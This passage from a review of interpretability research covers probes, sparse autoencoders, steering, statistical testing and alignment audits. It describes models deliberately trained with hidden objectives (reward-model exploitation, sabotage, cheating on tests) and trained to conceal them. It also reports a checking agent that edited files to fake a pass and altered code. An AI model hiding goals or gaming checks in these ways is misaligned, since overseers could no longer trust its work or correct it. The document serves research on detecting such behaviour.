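With only four models, chance could produce both positive and negative trends. But when Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the test items, each wording gave much the same trend in both halves, so the wording was responsible. A single pair of wordings scored 0.018 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. In a further analysis of 12 ways to follow the published method, details such as whether to ignore tokens that contain only spaces accounted for 27.5% of the variation. The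 exact percentages depend on Noël's choice of wordings and models.

A Bonferroni correction would be too strict for 37 million tests that largely duplicate one another. A better method is to shuffle the labels, repeat the entire search, and count how often the shuffled labels give a result at least as good as the real ones. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, did this with exam questions from 16 subjects, eight of which they had labelled as mainly testing knowledge and eight as mainly testing reasoning. For each of the 12,870 ways to split the subjects into two groups of eight, they chose the best location in the model again and trained a new probe.

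The real labels beat almost all the shuffled ones in each of five models, with p-values between 0.0016 and 0.0042, so the search for the best location could not explain the result. Whole subjects were shuffled because questions from one subject share vocabulary and format and are therefore not independent.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are another way to control the FDR. They test whether a latent adds information about the label beyond what the other latents provide. Enkhbayar used them in the 2025 scan of film reviews described earlier, which covered 512 latents:

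1. Create a fake copy of each latent without using the labels. The copies should be correlated with one another, and with the other real latents, in the same way as the originals are.
2. Train one classifier on all 1,024 real and fake latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each copy's weight from the size of the original's weight. For a latent with nothing to add, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative.
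4. Use the large negative differences to estimate how many of the large positive ones are due to chance, and choose the cut-off accordingly.

If *W* is the difference, the cut-off *t* is the smallest value for which:

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

The cut-off was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. At most 11 latents can therefore have scored −0.158 or lower, because 12/129 is just under 10%.

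Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry real information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the test can miss real associations. If two latents carry the same information, neither adds much to what the other provides, so the method may select neither even though each tracks sentiment well. The unselected latents had an average score of 0.011, which weakly suggests that some of them carry information, since pure noise would average zero or slightly less once the highest scores were removed. Enkhbayar describes the latents with the most negative scores as misleading, but the method uses such scores to estimate the effect of chance.

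He also suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole procedure, so the false share of any one list could be much higher or lower. For example, a method that returned a perfect list nine times out of ten and an entirely false list the tenth time would have an FDR of 10%.

Even on average, the guarantee holds only approximately here. It requires copies that are statistically interchangeable with the originals, but Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. SAE latents don't follow one, because they are never negative and are often exactly zero. One of the highest-scoring latents was active on only 5% of the sentences, while a Gaussian copy would have a nonzero value on nearly all of them. Enkhbayar acknowledges the approximation in the abstract but says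 elsewhere that the guarantee holds for any distribution.

Enkhbayar calls the selected latents genuine computational features, but the test measures only their association with the labels. Guo and colleagues point out that controlling selection errors this way does not test the effect of an intervention.

### Comparing a model with an untrained copy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates a problem that correcting for multiple testing cannot solve. The researchers replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and correlated the principal components of its activations with the sentiment of the reviews. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. A correction would probably remove these. But a probe trained on the random activations also predicted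 sentiment better than chance. As with SAEs trained on random networks, the words in the input were enough to produce this result, because a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews.

The researchers therefore propose testing a result against random networks as well as against guesswork. They train the same kind of probe on *B* copies of the model with random weights, and calculate:

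p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained model) / (B + 1)

If four of 100 random copies match the trained model, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05. Researchers can make the copies without training them. Twenty copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them match.

Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. Part-of-speech probes beat the random copies only in the middle layers. The team also tested whether Pythia-160M represents the locations of places, this time keeping the model's embeddings (the numbers it starts from for each token) and randomising only the layers that process them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, and the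 final trained layers did clearly better than that. The model's processing therefore added some geographical information, but much of that information was already in the embeddings.

A probe that fails this test may still have found real information. A filter for harmful requests, for example, can work with information taken directly from the words. The source of the information matters more for deception, because an untrained network has no intention to deceive. If a deception probe works equally well on copies of the model with random weights, it must be detecting something in the text.

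### More data makes confounds significant

With *n* texts, a correlation of *r* is about *r*√*n* standard errors from zero, so with enough texts even a trivial difference between two groups becomes statistically significant.

Suppose deceptive answers are slightly longer than honest ones, so that length correlates at 0.1 with the label. A latent that correlates at 0.3 with length, but has nothing to do with deception, will then correlate at about 0.03 with the label. This correlation would be far from significant with 1,000 texts, but its p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰ with 100,000. A stricter correction would not help, because the association is real and only its interpretation is wrong.

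For example, in the study of exam questions, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad trained a similar classifier on short sequences of letters from the questions, and it did nearly as well as the probe. The probe's advantage was between 0.017 and 0.070 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was not significant in any of the five models. The study could have missed a moderate advantage, but it found no good evidence that the probe detected a difference between recalling knowledge and reasoning.

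Noël found a similar problem in the standard data for scoring test-awareness probes. The examples of testing were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the examples of ordinary use were real user requests. A direction with no information about testing reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

Researchers can reduce such problems by matching the two groups of texts for length and topic, or by controlling for both in the regression, as geneticists do with ancestry. They can also report how much a probe or latent improves on a classifier that sees only the text. That improvement is more informative than a p-value when the sample is large.

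### Levels of replication

Running the same code on the same data again checks the calculation. A replication tests the claim on something new, and what it can reveal depends on what the researchers change:

| What changes | Errors this can reveal | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Chance associations | Confounds built into the way the prompts are written |
| The people who write the examples and labels | One team's wording or definition | Confounds common to most examples of the concept |
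| The SAE's training run | Latents that appear in only one dictionary | Errors that the training objective encourages, such as absorption |
| The model | Findings specific to one model | Mistakes in the method that apply to every model |
| The team | Coding errors and unreported choices | Assumptions that both teams share |

A claim should be no broader than the replication that supports it, though it doesn't have to replicate at every level. By the standard geneticists set in 2007, the direction and rough size of the effect should also match.

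#### New prompts and labels

Even a new sample of prompts can change the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied circuits, which are small sets of internal connections that appear to carry out a task. They tested three language models on three simple tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its noun. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

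Drawing new samples from the same examples gave an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 at that overlap. Paraphrased prompts gave an overlap of 0.80, and newly generated examples gave 0.79. Resampling may have given less stable results because each sample repeats some examples and leaves out about a third of the originals.

Changes in the method had larger effects. On one task, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model about 20% of the time, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Their results mostly concern fast approximations for finding circuits and don't directly show how stable probes or SAE latents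 are.

Testing on new prompts also can't show whether researchers chose the right part of the model to study. For *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), researchers chose a layer using 20 examples and an attention head using 25, then confirmed the effect on unseen examples. The paper notes that this doesn't validate the choice of layer, since another screening method might have picked a different one. The same kind of search picked a different layer in the paper's second group of tasks.

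Less evidence exists about independently written labels, but it suggests that they matter. An automated reviewer disagreed with about a third of the "lie" labels in one part of *Liars' Bench*, as described earlier. Noël found that directions from different wordings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, while directions from the same wording and different tasks were almost identical. A team that generates 10,000 more prompts from its own template may therefore replicate its direction almost perfectly, even if another team's template would not produce it.

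#### New dictionaries and models

A particular latent often doesn't reappear when an SAE is retrained. In the studies described earlier, the share of latents that recurred ranged from about 30% to 75%. A missing latent doesn't refute the original finding, so researchers can repeat the scan with the new SAE and check whether any latent, or a small group of them, predicts and affects the behaviour as the original did.

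When researchers test whether a feature replicates in a different model, the result can depend on how they compare the two models. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different random starting points, and trained an SAE on each. By a common measure, cosine similarity above 0.5, about 98% of the latents in one SAE had a match in another. But an SAE trained on one version reconstructed another version's activations less accurately than predicting their average would have. McCann then used a single batch of activations to estimate a rotation that aligned the second version's activations with the first's. After he applied it, the SAE worked almost as well on the second version as on its own model.

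A replication would have passed if it compared only the dictionaries, but failed if it applied the original SAE directly. Steering vectors moved between the models without the rotation had the opposite of their intended effect. These models are tiny by current standards, and McCann notes that nobody has tested the result on models with more than 10 billion parameters.

Trott lists five ways a component in one model can correspond to a component in another. It can do the same job, appear at the same point in training, occupy a similar position, connect to similar components, or have similar weights. A claim may hold in some of these ways and fail in others, so researchers should specify which they mean. For a safety monitor, doing the same job usually matters most.

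### AI agents as replicators

Few researchers have time to repeat other people's experiments, and AI agents could save much of that time. For now, when an agent fails to reproduce a result, the agent's limitations may be as likely a cause as a flaw in the paper. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning papers. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers whose code, data and trained models were all available. It reproduced 27% when it had to train the model itself and 12% when there was no code. Every agent failed on most papers even in the first group, where the researchers had checked that the necessary materials were available.

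*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent that checks interpretability projects by running their code. The agent found at least one reproducibility problem in more than 90% of the 30 projects it examined. AI agents had produced 20 of those projects, and the problems included missing software packages and redundant code. A project also failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. The result therefore doesn't mean that 90% of interpretability findings are false.

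Some of the problems were serious. One AI-written report said its results "strongly" supported a proposed circuit, although the circuit's performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Another based its main measure on the first 20 examples without saying so. One published project by human researchers lacked the code for its probes.

The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, and 51 others that they had missed. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, and it sometimes altered code that it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and used another agent to check its replications.

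Agents can also attempt a replication without seeing the original work. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, gave agents the central claims of 16 interpretability papers and had them design their own experiments. Human experts rated the quality of the best system's work between 83% and 92% on each of four aspects, such as experimental design and data handling. An agent could score well after finding that a claim was false, so the scores don't show what share of the claims held up. Researchers would need that share to compare interpretability with candidate-gene research.

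### A scan followed by a test fixed in advance

A two-stage design lets researchers explore freely and still reach a reliable conclusion. They first scan for promising latents, then test a few of them on new data using rules they wrote down beforehand. The following example uses invented numbers.

A developer finds that its coding agent sometimes says it has run tests on a program when it has not. Researchers can identify the false statements from computer logs, without judging the agent's intentions. They collect 4,000 transcripts, each from a different software project. Half contain a false statement, and the transcripts in the two halves are similar in length and programming language.

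The researchers record all 32,768 latents of one SAE just before each statement. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selects 200 latents at a target false discovery rate of 10%, so on average up to about 20 of them would be chance findings. The researchers can now explore as they like. They read descriptions, retrain the SAE to see which latents recur, and use gradients to estimate which latents affect the agent's statements. This leaves three candidates.

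Before collecting more data, they register their code and the following rules:

- They will use the same three latents, layer and token position.
- Another team will write 1,000 new programming tasks.
- Each latent must predict false statements with a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017.
- Its AUROC must be at least 0.05 higher than that of a classifier that reads only the transcript.
- Ablating it must reduce false statements by at least a quarter, while ablating equally active latents chosen at random must not.

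On the new tasks, the agent makes 300 false statements, and the text classifier has an AUROC of 0.77. The results are:

| Latent | AUROC | False statements after ablation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.79 | 290 | Fails: adds little to the text and has little effect |
| B | 0.85 | 190 | Passes |
| C | 0.52 | 305 | Fails: no clear association |
| Random latents | 0.50 | 296 | Comparison |

Latent A would have been highly significant in an ordinary test, but the text explains nearly all of its success. Latent C was probably a chance finding.

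The researchers correct for only three tests because the new tasks were not used to choose the latents. If the confirmatory test has 80% power, a significant result multiplies the odds that an association is real by 0.8/0.017, or about 48. Because of the winner's curse, the second sample has to be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the scan suggested.

Some researchers already use parts of this design. Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and used 1,755 others to measure the effects of interventions. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) chose the layers for its probes in a pilot study and registered the choice along with its code. Every layer passed the same checks again on the confirmatory data.

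The design doesn't show that the scan found everything. A latent that the researchers discarded, or that the SAE never learned, could matter more than latent B. If they change the layer or the pass mark after seeing the results for latent B, they are exploring again and need another set of new tasks.

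## Which approach does better when the concept is known?

When researchers can name a concept and collect labelled examples, probes on raw activations usually detect it better than SAE latents do. The comparison is closer for steering, where SAEs improved once researchers chose latents more carefully, but a plain instruction in the prompt still works better. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should instead be used to find concepts nobody has named. The evidence for that is encouraging, but few of the successes inside models were compared with a strong alternative method.

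### Detection on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each text, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the raw activations and compared them with logistic regression on 16 or 128 selected latents.

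The researchers simulated a practitioner who picks the method with the best score on separate validation data and only then measures it on the test data, which avoids reporting the best of many attempts. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance was slightly lower than when no SAE probes were available.

The team expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents is less able to fit noise. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions.

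They also often did worse on eight test sets that differed from the training data. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". One latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would miss the French phrase.

Anthropic earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that such probes beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of the tasks they tried, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that read only the last token. But the figure fell from 19.6% to 8.7% once they added a baseline that could also read the whole prompt, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from comparison with weaker baselines. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent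 Work on SAE Probing*, the team called its results "substantially more negative" than those it had posted a few months before.

Some of the 113 tasks concern similar concepts, so the tasks are not 113 independent tests. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts all 113 into 60 families. In the same paper, a new training objective for SAEs, tried on a small model, did not improve probes that use one to five latents.

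### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar test on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as one that asked for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request.

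A linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE latent could separate even the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents could separate them, but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

The SAE had also discarded relevant information. An ordinary linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions had a lower AUROC than one trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones.

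The team then gave SAE research lower priority, citing this result, the work of Kantamneni's and Wu's groups, and the known faults of SAEs, such as absorption. It still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. The linear probe's near-perfect score does not carry over to deception, where most probes lost accuracy outside their training setting.

Single latents do especially badly. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures. A linear probe for strands, a common structure, had an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single latent had 0.51. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) But a probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the ordinary probe's performance in one part of the model and 82% in another. The SAE had kept most of the information but spread it across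 many latents. Similarly, the single best genetic variant predicts height poorly because the relevant information is spread across many variants.

### Do these tests measure the quality of SAEs?

Most of these comparisons test classifiers that use only a few latents, and such a classifier can fail even if the SAE's dictionary is perfect. Suppose harmful requests come in 40 kinds and the SAE has an accurate latent for each. A probe limited to 16 latents will miss at least 24 kinds, while a linear probe on the raw activations can learn one direction that responds to all 40.

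A perfect dictionary would also have accurate latents for misleading cues, such as the format of a prompt, and nothing in particular keeps a probe with few latents from using them. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true features might give only a mild advantage. Smith and colleagues are unsure, in hindsight, whether an ideal SAE should have beaten a linear probe.

These results don't show that the latents are false, so that part of the objection is correct. But the objection doesn't explain the loss of 0.048, because the probe on the reconstructions could use every latent. A developer who needs a monitor for harmful requests also has to choose the method that works, regardless of why the other one failed.

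### Steering on AxBench

Besides the detection test described earlier, Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on the same 500 concepts. They had Gemma 2 answer ordinary instructions while they steered it towards a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

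score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Points of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit if it makes the model talk about the bridge regardless of what the user asked.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
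| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Targeted methods were not better at every task. The linear probe was among the best detectors, but steering with its direction worked less well than steering with an SAE latent. Choosing latents with labels, which had greatly improved detection, did not improve steering.

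The detection scores are also weak evidence about abstract concepts. A classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914, almost the same as the latents chosen with labels. The 500 concepts came from the SAEs' own automatic descriptions, which should have favoured the SAEs, but many of the descriptions were poor.

### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

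Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that Wu and colleagues had steered with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes next, and few do both.

To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction would promote most if the model turned it directly into a prediction. A latent's input score is the share of the tokens on which it is most active that also appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and take the listed token that the model then ranks highest:

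output score = P(with the latent amplified) − P(without), where P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here *p* is the token's probability, *r* is its rank and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If amplification takes "hair" from very unlikely to the model's top prediction, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

One latent in an early layer was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" in a later layer had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. A researcher who chose latents by the texts that activate them would have preferred the "primary" latent.

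Arad and colleagues then repeated the steering test with latents whose output score was at least 0.1. The table shows scores for the larger Gemma model at two layers, with the figures for LoRA and prompting taken from Wu and colleagues:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
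| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold improvement is roughly the gap between the filtered result and the original one. Compared with the paper's own unfiltered rerun, the filtered score was 1.9 times as high at one layer and 1.2 times as high at the other. The filter also removes concepts, so the SAE score is an average over only those whose latents passed, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover all of them. A developer who wants to steer a particular behaviour can't switch to a different one just because it has a better latent.

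Later work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing latents only by their correlation with a behaviour gives worse results than necessary across several steering methods and tasks. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token, and this ranking beat the output score on all three models tested.

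In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted the benchmark in *Steering LLMs?*, focusing on the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and the tags their writers had given them. They looked for latents whose activity matched a tag, dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the best 50 latent-tag pairs from each forum. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark.

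The results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose with these simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the tags, so the SAE and LoRA scores concern different concepts. They also kept only the best 50 pairs, so the choice of concepts depended on the SAE. Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to have come from matching latents with human tags.

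The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that when labels exist, methods trained on them often beat SAEs at both detection and steering, but that SAEs remain preferable for exploration. The case for label-trained methods is solid for detection. For steering, well-chosen SAE latents may now be close to LoRA on the concepts they cover, and prompting is clearly ahead of both. But prompting can't always replace steering. For example, an auditor can hardly suppress a model's awareness of being tested by telling it to ignore the test.

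### Are SAEs for unknown concepts?

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they all involve concepts that researchers specified in advance. The successes, they say, came from tasks where the goal was to find the concept. The 2026 version of their argument is softer than the original and allows that SAEs may prove useful for known concepts too.

The record only partly fits this division. The failures, including an attempt to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, do involve known concepts. But Peng and colleagues themselves cite successes with known concepts too, including the steering results of Arad's team and the removal of concepts from image generators. Large comparisons are also easier to run on known concepts, because labels make the results simple to score. The lack of similar failures on unknown concepts may just mean that fewer people have tested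 for them.

They explain the failures by noting that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation, and that developers train models to follow prompts. Both points are sound, but the loss of information would also harm discovery, because the researcher never sees a concept that the SAE drops.

A better reason to treat discovery differently is that researchers can check a discovered concept without the SAE. Suppose a latent leads researchers to suspect that surprising headlines get more clicks, but it is active on only half of the surprising headlines. It would be a poor detector of surprise, but it is still useful for discovery because researchers can now mark every headline for surprise and test the idea directly. Such tests can catch false suggestions, but they can't reveal concepts the SAE missed.

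### Evidence from hypothesis generation

The remaining premise is that other methods are worse at producing lists of unknown concepts. To support it, Peng and colleagues rely mainly on the headline research described earlier, a 2025 study in which Movva and colleagues selected SAE latents that predict clicks and then interpreted them. The same study also looked for concepts that predict the party of a speaker in Congress.

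Movva and colleagues did compare this method with serious alternatives: prompting a language model for hypotheses, topic models, and counts of short phrases. They also ran their procedure without the SAE to isolate what the SAE contributes. The SAE version produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Confounding remains possible, so *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds controls for other variables to the selection step. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE hypotheses with formal tests of many hypotheses at once. A current comparison would also have to include newer rival methods that use AI agents. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) uses agents to propose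 and test hypotheses on similar tasks, including pairs of headlines, and counts the hypotheses that survive a Bonferroni correction.

More importantly for safety, these studies are about texts and readers. They show that SAEs can find patterns in a dataset, and an auditor could apply the method to a model's answers. Researchers have applied it to data used to train chatbots, and found that human raters often preferred toxic responses and marked down those that emphasised environmental sustainability. But finding a pattern in a model's answers is different from finding the structure inside the model that produces those answers.

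For internal structure, Peng and colleagues point to Anthropic's work with a close relative of the SAE. That work revealed the planned rhyme on "rabbit" and also how a model adds 36 and 59. One latent represented a final digit of 5, another represented sums of roughly 40 plus 50, and the two combined to give 95. Few people would have thought to train a probe for either. Peng and colleagues describe no competing method for these cases, so the cases show that researchers can make discoveries with such tools, but not that the tools are better for this than the alternatives.

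Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with probes at finding faults in datasets. They noticed that a latent for punctuation could distinguish AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in their data more often ended with a full stop. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. On a set of sentences labelled for grammar, a latent and a probe both exposed many wrong labels.

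These ties are less fair to SAEs than they look, because the researchers already knew what the probe should reveal. In a similar case, Smith and colleagues discovered through an SAE latent for question marks that only their harmless examples contained questions, and they doubt they would have noticed this with probes alone. They corrected the data before training anything, so part of their near-perfect linear probe's success was due to an SAE. A fair comparison would give the same flawed data to two teams, only one of which had an SAE, without telling either what the flaw was.

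## Which approach finds hidden behaviour that nobody named in advance?

When researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask others to find it, the best results have mostly come from clever prompting or searching the training data. SAEs have rarely helped. A newer exploratory method, which describes activations in sentences, did better in one such test. In the best-documented cases from real models, exploratory methods explained behaviour that people had already noticed or suspected.

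### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide the reason. Teams had to discover that the model was exploiting flaws in reward models, and not just notice a symptom such as chocolate in every recipe.

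Three of the four teams succeeded. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams' tools included SAEs, but the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed, because these teams could also search the training data.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents needed both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. They succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed when those documents were left out. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations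 of LLM Activations*, therefore suggest that the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search the training data. A developer who has that data can search it directly.

Some evidence suggests that an SAE can help without the documents. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B for *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025). Their model also exploited five biases they had left out of its later training, so it had learned more than a list of habits. Prompting tricks that had exposed the original model in up to 11% of samples almost never worked on this one.

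The researchers then examined an SAE trained only on ordinary conversations. One latent was active when the model added needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all planted biases. It was also active on the invented documents. But on ordinary text it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so its usual label would not have suggested a hidden objective. The researchers also already knew the objective when they picked this latent out of the 20 most active. They say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know the objective.

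### AuditBench

A single game can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B and planted 14 behaviours in them, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests or a habit of cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

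The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many attempts to have the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
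| Many answers whose opening words the auditor supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the prompts for the three best tools. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

SAEs helped little with any type of model. Five tools that use the model's internals, including SAEs and steering vectors, raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points.

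Targeted search did no better here. The honesty vector, a targeted tool, did the most harm. Models steered with it often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

SAEs did seem to help in one case. When a model was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, an agent that could only chat with it found the behaviour in one of 16 runs. With an SAE, the agent found it in eight of 16. The SAE's latents for AI governance led the agent to ask about specific laws. In a single comparison, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 130 tries, but Sheshadri and colleagues could pick their example from 56 models. Three other tools found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

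Sometimes an SAE showed the right clue and the agent didn't use it. For the model that cheated on programming tests, one latent represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed the clue, so the SAEs' poor record may be partly due to the agent.

The ranking may also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviours. Having the model continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained with documents, probably because those models reproduced similar documents. The method's advantage was much smaller for models trained on conversations, and it largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession. A model whose hidden goal emerged by accident might have no such documents to reproduce.

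Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. The saboteurs were much easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

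### How an activation becomes a paragraph

Unlike an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only that description, and tries to produce the original activation.
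3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and trains the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The measure of success is the share of variation explained:

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the reconstruction has removed a 0.70 share of the error. The NLAs in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on this measure.

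This objective doesn't require readable text, so two copies of a model could develop a private code. Some early attempts degenerated into garbled text as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

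The researcher supplies no concept, but the method still builds in expectations. The initial summaries were generated with a prompt for the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and the style of those summaries persisted.

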